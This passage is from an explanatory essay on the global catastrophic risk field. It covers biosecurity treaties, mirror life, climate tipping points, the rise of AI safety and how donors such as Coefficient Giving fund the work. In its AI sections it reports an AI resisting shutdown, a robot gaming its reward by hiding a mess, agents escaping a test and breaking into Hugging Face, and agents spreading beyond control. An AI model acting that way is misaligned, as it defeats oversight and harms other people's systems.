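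ALLFED set up a policy team in 2024 to persuade governments to plan for such disasters. It asks them to pay for research on moving crops, support the production of resilient foods and write national plans in advance. One of its first subjects was Argentina, where it worked with a Spanish-speaking research group, the Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales. Argentina's crops contain enough calories for about 600 million people, but most are used for meat and biofuel. If this continued after the worst nuclear war, the country could not feed its own people. If people ate the crops instead, it could feed almost four times its population. Other researchers have written a similar plan for New Zealand. These are proposals, not official policy.

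### A weapons treaty with a handful of staff

The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, bans countries from developing or possessing germ weapons. Nearly 190 countries have joined it. But the convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret weapons programme for years after joining. Governments later negotiated over inspections until the United States rejected the draft agreement in 2001.

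The convention's only permanent staff work in the Implementation Support Unit, a Geneva office that began with three people and gained a fourth post after a conference in 2022. They organise meetings, help countries to write national laws and collect yearly reports on laboratories and vaccine factories, though many governments don't send one. In *The Precipice*, Ord noted that the convention's budget was smaller than that of an average McDonald's restaurant. By contrast, the body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons has about 500 staff, including inspectors.

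The 2022 conference also set up a working group to discuss inspections and ways to keep up with new science. Its members decide by consensus, so a single country can block a proposal. In December 2024 they failed to agree on a plan for permanent scientific advice. A larger office would help, but it could not change the consensus rule.

### University centres and DNA orders

Much of the work therefore happens outside the convention. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, in Baltimore, is one of the best-known university centres. D. A. Henderson, who had led the campaign that eradicated smallpox, founded it in 1998. Its staff study natural outbreaks and deliberate attacks, and run exercises in which officials respond to an imaginary epidemic. An exercise in October 2019, shortly before Covid-19, was about a new coronavirus. Georgetown University and King's College London also have groups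 that work on these subjects.

Researchers on engineered disease have an advantage over those who study nuclear winter, because outbreaks happen every year. A doctor, an epidemiologist and a government lawyer may all have worked on the same epidemic before anyone asks them about a biological weapon. They can also see which of their ideas worked.

Other groups try to stop people from buying dangerous genetic material. Laboratories routinely order custom-made DNA from companies, several of which formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009. Its members screen orders and customers. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), which grew out of the Nuclear Threat Initiative and opened in Geneva in 2024, develops common standards and free screening software. SecureDNA, a Swiss foundation, also offers free screening. Companies that screen carefully have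 costs that their less careful competitors avoid, so many of those involved want governments to make screening compulsory.

These groups have already practised handling a sensitive discovery through their work on screening. In 2023 Microsoft researchers found that AI tools could redesign harmful proteins in ways that screening software missed. They told DNA companies and government officials privately, helped to improve the software, and waited until October 2025 to publish the results in *Science*. IBBIS controls access to the most sensitive data. The improved software still misses a few of the redesigned proteins, but the companies had time to respond before the problem became public.

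### The warning about mirror life

Scientists warned against mirror life before anyone had built it, which is rarer. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands. Life on Earth uses mostly one form of each molecule, while a mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout.

Some scientists, including Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had hoped to make a mirror cell and worked towards it. Building one could teach biologists a lot about how life works, and mirror-image molecules might make long-lasting medicines because they break down slowly in the body.

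Immune systems recognise bacteria partly by the shapes of their molecules, so they might not respond properly to a mirror bacterium. Viruses and other natural enemies that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also fail to attack it. If it escaped and found enough food, it could infect people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

No single specialist could judge how serious the danger from a mirror cell was. Synthetic biologists knew how close anyone was to making one, but immunologists knew more about whether the body would fight it, and ecologists knew more about whether it could survive outdoors. Adamala and others who had worked on mirror molecules discussed it with experts in these fields and in biosecurity. They became more worried, and Adamala stopped working towards a mirror cell.

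On 12 December 2024, 38 scientists, including the Nobel laureates Jack Szostak and Greg Winter, published a warning about mirror bacteria in *Science*, with a technical report of about 300 pages. The group thought mirror bacteria were probably at least a decade away and would take a large investment. It argued that nobody should create them unless strong new evidence showed they would be safe, and that funders should not support the attempt. It did not object to most research on mirror-image molecules.

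The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit that supports discussion of mirror life, helped bring more people together. Scientists discussed the subject at Asilomar in California in February 2025, and the Institut Pasteur in Paris hosted a conference on the risks in June. Another meeting followed at the University of Manchester in September, and the organisers planned one in Singapore. The same year, a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium on creating mirror organisms.

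Most participants agree that nobody should make a mirror organism, but they have found it harder to agree on where the research should stop. Some chemists fear that early limits would hold back useful medicines because of a distant danger, while others would rather stop well before anyone is close to making a living mirror cell.

None of these meetings produced a binding rule. The Biological Weapons Convention would cover a mirror bacterium made as a weapon, because it bans hostile uses of any germ, whatever its origin. But it allows research for peaceful purposes, and a mirror bacterium would most likely come from such research. By late 2026 scientists had only a shared norm, which works only if laboratories and funders in every country choose to follow it.

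### A comparison with Asilomar in 1975

The California meeting in 2025 marked the fiftieth anniversary of a more famous meeting. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, and some feared the results might be dangerous. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, postponed an experiment after colleagues objected. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists publicly asked researchers everywhere to pause certain kinds of work.

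About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in February 1975 to decide how to resume the research. They agreed to match the precautions to the risk of each experiment and to put off the most dangerous ones. The US National Institutes of Health issued rules along these lines in 1976 and relaxed them as biologists gained experience and found little sign of harm.

In both cases, researchers warned about the dangers of their own field before an accident happened. But the scientists at Asilomar wanted to restart work they could already do, and thought good laboratory precautions would make most of it safe. The mirror-life group doubts that any precautions would be good enough, so it wants people to give up trying to create mirror life.

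The organisers of Asilomar also left biological weapons and most ethical questions off the agenda, and critics complained that scientists were writing the rules for themselves. The mirror-life group brought in ecologists and security experts before it published anything, but it too consisted almost entirely of experts.

Enforcement was simpler in 1975 because the National Institutes of Health paid for much of the relevant American research and could withdraw a grant from anyone who broke its rules. Today, scientists working on mirror life might get money in many countries, or from a private investor who wanted no publicity.

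Mirror life is unusually easy to give up, however, since nobody has a laboratory full of mirror bacteria or a business that sells them. Virologists have found it much harder to agree on whether to give up experiments that might make influenza spread more easily. Leading researchers paused some of this work in 2012 but resumed it about a year later, and the US government stopped funding certain experiments between 2014 and 2017. Supporters believed the research would help the world prepare for a pandemic, while opponents thought it might start one, and they still disagree.

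## How do climate change and AI fit in?

Climate change and AI each have a research field much larger than the generalist community. Climate science developed separately, and the generalists mostly borrow its results. AI safety began partly in the generalists' own institutes and has since outgrown them.

### Why climate science developed separately

By 2002, when Bostrom defined existential risk, scientists had been measuring carbon dioxide in the air continuously for more than forty years. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research for governments, had published three large assessments. The physical-science volume of its latest assessment, from 2021, cites more than 14,000 papers, over twelve times the number of documents in Jehn and colleagues' map of research on global catastrophic risk.

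Climate scientists therefore had their own data, journals and access to governments. Most wanted to know how much the world would warm on a given path of emissions, and how that would affect harvests, coasts and health. Few asked whether warming could end civilisation. Many generalists thought AI or an engineered disease was more likely than climate change to kill everyone, since even severe warming would leave much of the Earth habitable.

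### The argument of *Climate Endgame*

In August 2022 Luke Kemp, then at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and ten colleagues published *Climate Endgame* in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They argued that scientists had dangerously neglected the worst cases of climate change, including worldwide societal collapse and human extinction. Several of Kemp's co-authors were prominent Earth scientists, such as Johan Rockström and Timothy Lenton, so the paper was a rare collaboration between Earth scientists and existential risk researchers.

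Kemp and colleagues call a rise of 3°C or more by 2100 "extreme". Warming on that scale is possible even if governments cut emissions, partly because nobody knows exactly how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. A standard approximation is:

warming ≈ *S* × log<sub>2</sub>(*C* ÷ 280)

Here *C* is the concentration of carbon dioxide in parts per million, 280 is its level before industry, and *S* is the warming from each doubling. The IPCC's best estimate of *S* is 3°C, with a very likely range of 2 to 5°C. At 450 parts per million, which is not far above today's level, the eventual warming would be:

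- if *S* is 2°C: 1.4°C
- if *S* is 3°C: 2.1°C
- if *S* is 5°C: 3.4°C

The full effect would take centuries, and the formula leaves out other gases. But it shows how a moderate concentration could cause extreme warming if the climate is unusually sensitive.

Kemp and colleagues worried less about heat alone than about hunger, extreme weather, war and disease, each of which can make the others worse. They estimated that by 2070 about 2 billion people could live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C, compared with about 30 million today. Those places would include parts of two nuclear-armed countries and contain seven laboratories that handle the most dangerous germs. Climate change could thus weaken the governments and institutions that keep other dangers under control.

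Their evidence of neglect came partly from earlier work by Florian Jehn, who later led the survey of the wider field. Jehn's team counted how often IPCC reports mentioned different amounts of warming, and found that warming of 3°C or more came up much less often than its probability justified. Kemp and colleagues proposed a special IPCC report on catastrophic climate change. They also pointed to nuclear winter as a case in which studying the worst outcome had led people to act.

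### The replies

Three researchers who study climate policy and emissions, Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr and Justin Ritchie, replied in the same journal. They agreed that catastrophic risks deserve study but denied that scientists had ignored extreme scenarios. Thousands of papers had used a scenario called RCP8.5, which assumes a huge increase in coal burning, and the three thought it implausible. They argued that the literature already made the future look worse than it was likely to be.

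Kemp and colleagues replied that using a high-emissions scenario is not the same as studying catastrophe. A researcher can use RCP8.5 to estimate maize yields in 2080 without asking what hungry people or their governments would do. They also rejected the fear, held by some climate scientists, that studying the worst cases is itself harmful. Michael Mann, for example, has long argued that predictions of doom can discourage action as effectively as denial does.

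Both sides had a point, because they were counting different things. Burgess and colleagues showed that studies of high emissions were common, and Jehn's counts showed that the IPCC gave little space to high temperatures. Neither result measures how likely a collapse is. Warming of 3°C is a realistic possibility. *The State of the ARC, Fall 2026* (Martin, Elliott and van Osdol, 2026) quotes an estimate by the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather that current policies would lead to about 2.9°C by 2100, with "massive uncertainties" in how the climate will respond. The IPCC has also moved some way towards the critics, and plans a chapter on abrupt changes and tipping points in its next assessment.

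### Tipping points and emergency measures

A tipping point is a threshold beyond which a change in the climate system keeps itself going. One of the most closely watched tipping points involves the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC), a system of currents that carries warm, salty water north. Near Greenland and Iceland the water cools, becomes denser and sinks, which draws more water from the south. Melting ice and extra rain dilute the surface water, so less of it sinks. The current then brings less salt north, and the water there becomes lighter still.

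A collapse of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation, a large system of ocean currents, would make north-western Europe much colder and shift the rains that tropical farmers depend on. In 2021 the IPCC had "medium confidence" that this would not happen before 2100. Some later studies suggest a greater danger, but direct measurements of the whole system began only in 2004, so researchers have a short record to judge from. Iceland declared a possible collapse a national security threat in 2025.

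In the same year, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds high-risk research, began a programme to build an early-warning system for tipping points. Its teams study the Greenland ice sheet and currents in the North Atlantic. This work resembles volcano monitoring, except that a volcano may have erupted many times before, while no scientist has ever watched an ice sheet pass a tipping point.

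Other groups study what people could do in an emergency. Some want to thicken Arctic sea ice or slow the flow of glaciers into the ocean. The best-known idea is to put reflective droplets into the stratosphere, as the eruption of Mount Pinatubo did in 1991. This could lower temperatures within about a year, but it would leave the carbon dioxide in place and might change rainfall in countries that had not agreed to it.

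It would also have to continue for decades. In 2013 Seth Baum and two colleagues described a "double catastrophe", in which a war or pandemic stops the flights that deliver the droplets. The warming that the droplets had been offsetting would then return within years, when people were least able to cope. This was a useful contribution from a generalist, because a specialist in either disaster might have missed the connection.

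### The summit in Reykjavík

The Global Risk and Stabilization Summit, planned for 12 and 13 October 2026 in Reykjavík, was an attempt to turn these scattered groups into a field. The host, Advanced Research for Climate Emergencies (ARC), expected more than 250 experts. ARC began about two years earlier as a part-time project at Renaissance Philanthropy, an American non-profit. It designs research programmes with a fixed end date, finds money for them and tries to turn promising laboratory ideas into working prototypes.

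ARC's website for the event, *The Global Risk and Stabilization Summit*, lists seven sponsors: Renaissance Philanthropy, the LAD Climate Fund, the Navigation Fund, the Kissick Family Foundation, Outlier Projects, the Spitzer Charitable Trust and Ocean Visions. Another 20 organisations helped convene the summit, including the American Geophysical Union, the Environmental Defense Fund and a professional body for British actuaries. ARC offered to pay for travel by Indigenous leaders, young people and participants from poorer countries.

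Participants were to split up by hazard on the first day, with separate groups for the Arctic and the AMOC, ice sheets and sea level, ecosystems, and the amount of sunlight the Earth reflects. On the second day they were to regroup by type of work, such as technology, governance, funding and communication. ARC wanted them to share what they knew, make their disagreements explicit and, if possible, agree on priorities for the next few years.

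Martin and colleagues at ARC call the new field "Earth systems stabilization", though they aren't sure the name will last. They estimate that less than 0.1 per cent of climate philanthropy goes to extreme risks. The figure depends on what counts as extreme, and ARC raises money for this work.

The choice of partners may also have affected the discussion. Sponsors and partners designed and led the sessions, and several of them, such as Reflective and the Degrees Initiative, exist mainly to do or support research on reflecting sunlight. Hundreds of academics have signed a call for governments not to develop that technology. A meeting with more of those opponents might have set different priorities.

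None of the main generalist institutes appears among the sponsors or partners. But one partner, the Federation of American Scientists, was founded by Manhattan Project veterans in 1945. It now works on climate change as well as nuclear weapons.

### From philosophy to the AI companies

AI safety has much closer ties to the generalists. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that a very capable machine with almost any goal would have reasons to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off, since both would help it reach the goal. Yudkowsky had been making similar arguments since the early 2000s. Neither could test these ideas on the AI systems of the time, which were far too weak.

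Some of the people who read such arguments went on to build the technology. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded the institute in Cambridge, was an early investor in DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, and later in Anthropic. OpenAI's founders said in 2015 that they wanted advanced AI to benefit everyone. Several of its senior staff left and founded Anthropic in 2021, partly to put more emphasis on safety.

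The career of Paul Christiano, an American computer scientist, shows how work on AI risk moved from theory into companies and then government. In 2016 Christiano, Dario Amodei and four others published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which focused on faults that engineers could study rather than on superintelligence. Its examples included a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because nobody told it not to, and one that covers up a mess because its reward depends on seeing no mess.

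In 2017 Christiano and researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for teaching a machine a task that is hard to define. People watched pairs of short clips of the machine's behaviour and chose the better one. A second program learned to predict their choices, and the machine learned to behave in ways that program predicted people would prefer. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 of these choices. Jan Leike, a co-author, had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute. OpenAI later used the same basic method to train ChatGPT.

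Christiano left OpenAI and founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, in 2021. Beth Barnes's team of testers there became the independent organisation METR in 2023. The British government set up an AI Safety Institute the same year, and the United States soon followed. Christiano became head of AI safety at the American institute in 2024. Britain has since renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States has renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

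Within about ten years the subject had laboratories, outside testers and government offices, all of which could run without philosophers. It also had something like a common research agenda. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) brings together proposals from dozens of researchers at universities and AI companies, along with people from governments and civil society. Its steering committee includes Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and several leading Chinese researchers. Participants revised it through several rounds of comments. People can agree on what to study without agreeing on how great the danger is, but a shared agenda is still better evidence of an epistemic community than a shared vocabulary would be.

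### Training newcomers

ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), which pairs newcomers with experienced AI safety researchers, shows how quickly the field has grown. It began as a side project by students connected with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, a generalist university group. The programme had five fellows in its first cohort and no permanent full-time staff. It now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people each, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is a large American funder and an early supporter of MATS.

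MATS accepts 4 to 7 per cent of applicants, which implies roughly 1,400 to 2,500 applications for every 100 places. It reports that more than 80 per cent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. That figure comes from the programme itself, and some alumni would have found jobs in the field anyway, because people who win such competitive places are already keen and able. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, acknowledges in the letter that his wife works for MATS.

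Other people enter the field in mid-career. In the summer of 2026 Jacob Tsimerman received a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, and immediately announced that he was moving from mathematical research to AI safety. He saw little future for the kind of mathematics he enjoyed and feared that AI might kill everyone. In September he announced the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which aims to apply mathematicians' training to AI safety.

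Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, joined its advisory panel despite being less worried than Tsimerman. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), Gowers writes that until recently he was more anxious about climate change. He argues that if mathematicians could cut the chance of extinction by 0.1 per cent, they would save more than 8 million lives on average. The arithmetic is right if he means a tenth of a percentage point, but nobody knows whether the institute could reduce the risk that much. Tsimerman thinks an international treaty to slow AI would probably do far more.

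### The warnings of 2026

AI scientists had issued a joint warning before, in May 2023. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* was a single sentence that ranked the danger with pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. But it did not explain how AI might cause extinction or recommend any specific action.

The statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published in July and signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, was more specific. The signatories wrote that the companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. Because no company or country wanted to slow down alone, the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".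 They wanted to make it possible to slow down later and did not ask for an immediate pause.

According to Fortune (2026), the signatories worried about two problems that could make each other worse. One is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do much of the work of designing their successors. The other is misalignment, in which a system's goals or behaviour differ from what its developers intended. If a misaligned system helped build the next one, people might have little time to notice and correct the fault.

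The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan. John Schulman, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, also signed, and urged the companies not to wait for the government before starting to design ways to slow down. By 19 September *Pacing the Frontier* had 1,386 signatories. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, warned in a comment on the statement that a badly designed system could make things worse.

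More warnings came in September, when an Anthropic researcher resigned. *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026) identifies the researcher as Jacob Coxon. *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’* (Chivers, 2026) reports Coxon's warning that the industry had not taken in the "civilizational stakes" of rushing towards superintelligence. Other prominent researchers backed the warning. Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). In The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent or more and called it "ridiculously high".

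The researchers could point to a recent incident in July, when OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. OpenAI paused some of its development afterwards. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) also describes an essay by Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, about agents that might earn money, buy their own computing power and spread beyond human control.

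In mid-September Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, called for AI companies to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI supported him. The US Treasury responded, according to Axios, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." China dismissed the proposal as a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. An expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought an agreement might be harder to reach than the nuclear treaties of the Cold War. Inspectors can count missiles, but an AI model is a set of files that someone can copy. However, the data centres needed to train the largest models are difficult to hide.

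### How widely do AI researchers share the alarm?

Even 1,386 signatures on a warning can't show what most researchers think, because the signers chose to sign. A survey is a better guide, although the answers depend heavily on the question.

In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London ran the largest survey of AI researchers' attitudes. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 54 per cent of the 4,260 respondents thought AI had more benefits than risks, 33 per cent thought the two were about equal, and 9 per cent thought the risks were greater. The team also asked an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* concludes from thousands of answers that most researchers are not concerned about this threat.

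But someone who worries most about misinformation may still think extinction is possible. In an earlier survey, AI Impacts, a research group that focuses on long-term risks, asked directly for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Half of the respondents answered 5 per cent or more. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises that wording for encouraging alarm. People asked an open question tend to name problems they already see around them, and might never raise a danger that a direct question would make them consider.

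By autumn 2026 many researchers wanted to slow AI down. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a new survey in which more than half of those questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This doesn't necessarily contradict the 2024 result, since a person can expect AI to do more good than harm and still want it to arrive more slowly. The new result combines supporters of a modest delay with those who want a complete halt, but it suggests that concern about the pace extends well beyond the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*.

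### The atomic scientists and the AI employees

The atomic scientists, like the AI scientists after them, warned about something they had helped to make. In July 1945 the physicist Leo Szilard and 69 others who worked on the Manhattan Project in Chicago signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless Japan had first refused detailed terms of surrender. The petition did not reach Truman before the attack on Hiroshima.

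Joseph Rotblat, who later organised the Pugwash conferences, left the Manhattan Project when he learned that Germany was no longer trying to build a bomb. Almost none of his colleagues did the same. Coxon's resignation was a similar decision, though some other researchers have also left AI companies over safety.

By 1947, when the Bulletin introduced its clock, many of the atomic scientists had gone back to universities and no longer depended on the weapons for their income. Everyone also knew what the weapons could do. By contrast, most of the people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* still worked for the companies concerned, and many AI employees own shares that will be worth more if their company succeeds. The signatories were also warning of a disaster that had not happened, which makes it harder to persuade a doubtful government.

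The AI employees, however, spoke earlier in the process than Szilard's group did. Szilard's group knew that one government controlled the bomb and would decide within weeks whether to drop it. AI companies compete, so no single president or chief executive can settle the matter. But competition also gives skilled employees more influence, because their employers would struggle to replace them.

### Does it help to work inside the companies?

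People who take safety jobs at AI companies usually give practical reasons. They can study the most capable models before anyone else and test ideas on computers that few universities could afford. A method that works can go straight into a product with hundreds of millions of users. They may also be present when managers decide whether a model is ready for release. They also argue that if everyone who worried about AI refused to work on it, the companies would hire less worried people instead.

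Some of these benefits are real, but they can have unwanted effects. The method that Christiano and colleagues published in 2017 made AI systems more likely to do what people wanted. It also made chatbots much more useful, and the success of ChatGPT intensified the AI race, which many safety researchers now want to slow.

Companies can also change their priorities. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team, led by Leike and Sutskever, that would work out how to control machines more intelligent than people. Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". That month journalists revealed that OpenAI had threatened to take away departing employees' shares if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI apologised and dropped the threat,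 but for years it may have deterred former employees from criticising the company publicly.

Pay creates a subtler pressure. Coefficient Giving says some people it tries to recruit could earn millions of dollars a year in safety jobs at big AI companies and think they would do about as much good there. They may be right, but the pay gives them an incentive to think so even if they're wrong.

Critics also object to a small group making choices for everyone else. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) discusses an interview with Tao Lin, who works on safeguards at Anthropic. Lin expected AI to make nearly everyone permanently unemployable and said people should be angry with its developers, including him. But he did not expect to meet those people. "We live in a bubble," he said. Teslo thinks this may come less from indifference than from working among similar people who hope to create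 a utopia. One interview can't show what thousands of employees believe, but it illustrates how someone can expect their work to cause enormous harm to strangers and still continue it.

Others question the companies' motives. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) asks whether September's calls for a slowdown were a safety measure or a "strategic retreat". If every company slowed down at once, the leading companies might stay ahead while spending less. A warning that AI could overthrow humanity also makes the product sound powerful. These suspicions apply more to the chief executives than to Coxon, who gave up a job, or to outside researchers with no shares in the companies.

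Company employees seem well placed to do technical safety work and to report what they see, but poorly placed to decide how much risk the public should accept. Outside testers such as METR can check some of their claims if the companies give them access.

Unlike outsiders, employees can stop building AI. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a joint stoppage by researchers at the leading companies. The first step would be to survey them on whether they would publicly sign any version of a conditional pledge. Signers would stop only if enough others did too, so nobody would have to give up a job just to let a rival catch up. But the pledge would have to cover researchers in China, or their continued work could give the US government the same reason for refusing to pause.

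## Who pays for the work?

Governments pay for most research on asteroids, climate change and natural outbreaks of disease. A few private donors pay for most work on AI safety, engineered disease and global catastrophic risk in general. These donors have shifted their giving sharply towards AI since 2024, and some groups that study other dangers have run short of money.

### Public and private money

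Governments usually have dedicated budgets for hazards they have worried about for decades. NASA pays for most of the search for dangerous asteroids, and national science agencies pay for most climate research. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £81 million over five years on its early-warning system for tipping points. World Health Organization (WHO) members approved a budget of $4.2 billion for 2026 and 2027.

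Governments spend heavily on nuclear weapons and the laboratories that design them, but many independent experts on arms control and some of the scientists who model nuclear winter depend on foundations. Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025) gave Alan Robock's group at Rutgers University about $3 million in 2017. The Future of Life Institute later gave about $4 million for research on the effects of nuclear war.

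AI safety also gets some public money, including about £66 million a year for Britain's AI Security Institute. But Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, thinks government institutes have struggled to keep their staff. He argued in an interview with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that donors can build expertise before governments are ready to regulate.

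The main private funders publish their own figures. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) covers the largest programme. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists a year of grants from Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who helped start the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

| Subject | Funder | Amount | Period | Source |
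|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | NASA's planetary defence programme | well over $100 million | 2024 | US federal budget |
| Public health | WHO | $4.2 billion | 2026–27 | WHO |
| Climate tipping points | ARIA | £81 million | five years from 2025 | ARIA |
| AI safety | AI Security Institute | about £66 million | 2025 | British government |
| AI safety | Coefficient Giving | over $1 billion expected | 2026 | Coefficient Giving |
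| Biosecurity | Coefficient Giving | over $150 million so far | 2026 | Coefficient Giving |
| Mostly AI safety | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $34.9 million | 2025 | Survival and Flourishing Fund |

These amounts are hard to compare. The WHO's budget pays for many kinds of health work, including polio vaccines and maternity care, and only a small part of it would help against an engineered disease. Coefficient counts a grant when it commits the money, although the recipient may spend it over several years. For example, its 2026 total includes $68 million that Epoch AI, a group that tracks progress in AI, will receive over three years.

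### How Coefficient Giving chooses its grants

Most of Coefficient's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2025, Coefficient directed more than $1 billion across all its causes, which include global health and farm animal welfare as well as catastrophic risks. Tuna told Stanford PACS (2026) that over $200 million of this came from other donors, so the couple supplied roughly four-fifths.

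Coefficient Giving chooses its causes by three criteria: importance (the scale of the problem), neglectedness (how little attention and money it already gets) and tractability (how much difference more money is likely to make). A cause has to do reasonably well on all three. The heat death of the universe, for example, is important and neglected but not tractable, because no grant could delay it.

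AI safety was neglected when Open Philanthropy began to fund it in 2015. Berger says his colleagues thought the danger was improbable but deserved attention because its effects could be so large. Early grants were small by today's standards. The student project that became the training programme MATS got $250,000 in 2019.

Coefficient also tries to equalise *marginal returns*, meaning the good that the next dollar would do in each area. If another $1 million would achieve more in biosecurity than in AI safety, it should move money to biosecurity until the returns are equal. A funder who thinks AI is the greatest danger may therefore still have good reason to fund other work. But Berger wrote in his March 2026 letter for Coefficient Giving that it needed to focus less on such comparisons as its budgets grew. Many of its best grants had gone to organisations it first had to help create.

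Once Coefficient has chosen a cause, its staff look for people to fund. Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* describes five stages:

1. An investigator finds a promising group, talks to it and writes a short case for senior staff.
2. If they agree, the investigator studies the plan in detail, usually for one to three months. The group spends about 20 hours answering questions.
3. Senior staff read a longer case and decide whether to recommend the grant.
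4. An outside partner, such as the couple's Good Ventures Foundation, carries out legal checks and pays the money. More than 99.5 per cent of the grants that reach this stage go ahead.
5. The investigator follows the group's progress and may begin a new investigation when the grant runs out.

Coefficient finds most recipients itself and only occasionally invites open applications. A group that interests none of its investigators may therefore never reach the first stage.

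In 2026 Coefficient made grant approval much faster. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Coefficient approved $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman's institute, which recruits mathematicians to AI safety, 12 days after the first conversation. It also approved $160 million, its largest AI safety grant so far, for Resolution, a new organisation led by the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving. Faster decisions save applicants a lot of waiting but give colleagues less chance to spot a mistake.

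Coefficient's grants for technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. With security and field-building included, the total rose from $168 million to $351 million. In March 2026 Berger warned that AI grants might not increase dramatically that year, but in August alone Coefficient committed $352 million, more than in the whole of 2025. According to Smith, it expects to give about $2 billion across all causes in 2026, with about half going to AI, up from about a third the year before.

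Coefficient Giving has a separate fund for work on catastrophic risks that falls outside its AI and biosecurity programmes. The fund has given more than $400 million, but it is a limited alternative to those programmes. According to Coefficient's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities*, the fund supports research fellowships, career advice and the effective altruism movement, and Coefficient's main interests among these risks are AI and bioengineering.

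### The Survival and Flourishing Fund's algorithm

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) is much smaller than Coefficient and works very differently. It organised $2 million in grants in 2019, $41 million in 2024 and $35 million in 2025, according to a copy of its website kept by Longterm Wiki. Tallinn is the main donor.

SFF asks several evaluators, known as recommenders, for their opinions of applications, and a computer program combines these with Tallinn's opinion of the recommenders. SFF calls this the S-Process, short for "simulation process".

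Each recommender draws a curve for each applicant, showing how useful another dollar would be given how much the applicant has already received. The first dollar might help keep a small group open, while the millionth might pay for a job the group can't fill. The recommender decides how valuable the first dollar is, how quickly the value falls, and when more money would be useless. Tallinn draws similar curves for the recommenders, showing how much he would value letting each of them direct another dollar.

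In a simplified example with invented numbers, Tallinn has $120,000 to divide between two recommenders, Ana and Ben, and every value falls by one point for each $10,000.

1. Tallinn rates the first dollar for Ana at 10 points and the first dollar for Ben at 6. The program gives Ana the first $40,000, which brings her value down to 6, and then splits the other $80,000 equally. Ana can direct $80,000 and Ben $40,000.
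2. Ana rates a biosecurity group at 10 and a food group at 6. The first $40,000 of her share goes to the biosecurity group, and the two groups split the rest. The biosecurity group gets $60,000 and the food group $20,000.
3. Ben sees no value in either group but rates an AI group at 8. It gets all of his $40,000.

Ana would have given the AI group nothing, but it still gets a third of the money. The method helps applicants who have at least one enthusiastic supporter, even if everyone else is doubtful. Committees often settle for proposals that nobody dislikes, so this method is useful for a fund that wants to support unusual ideas.

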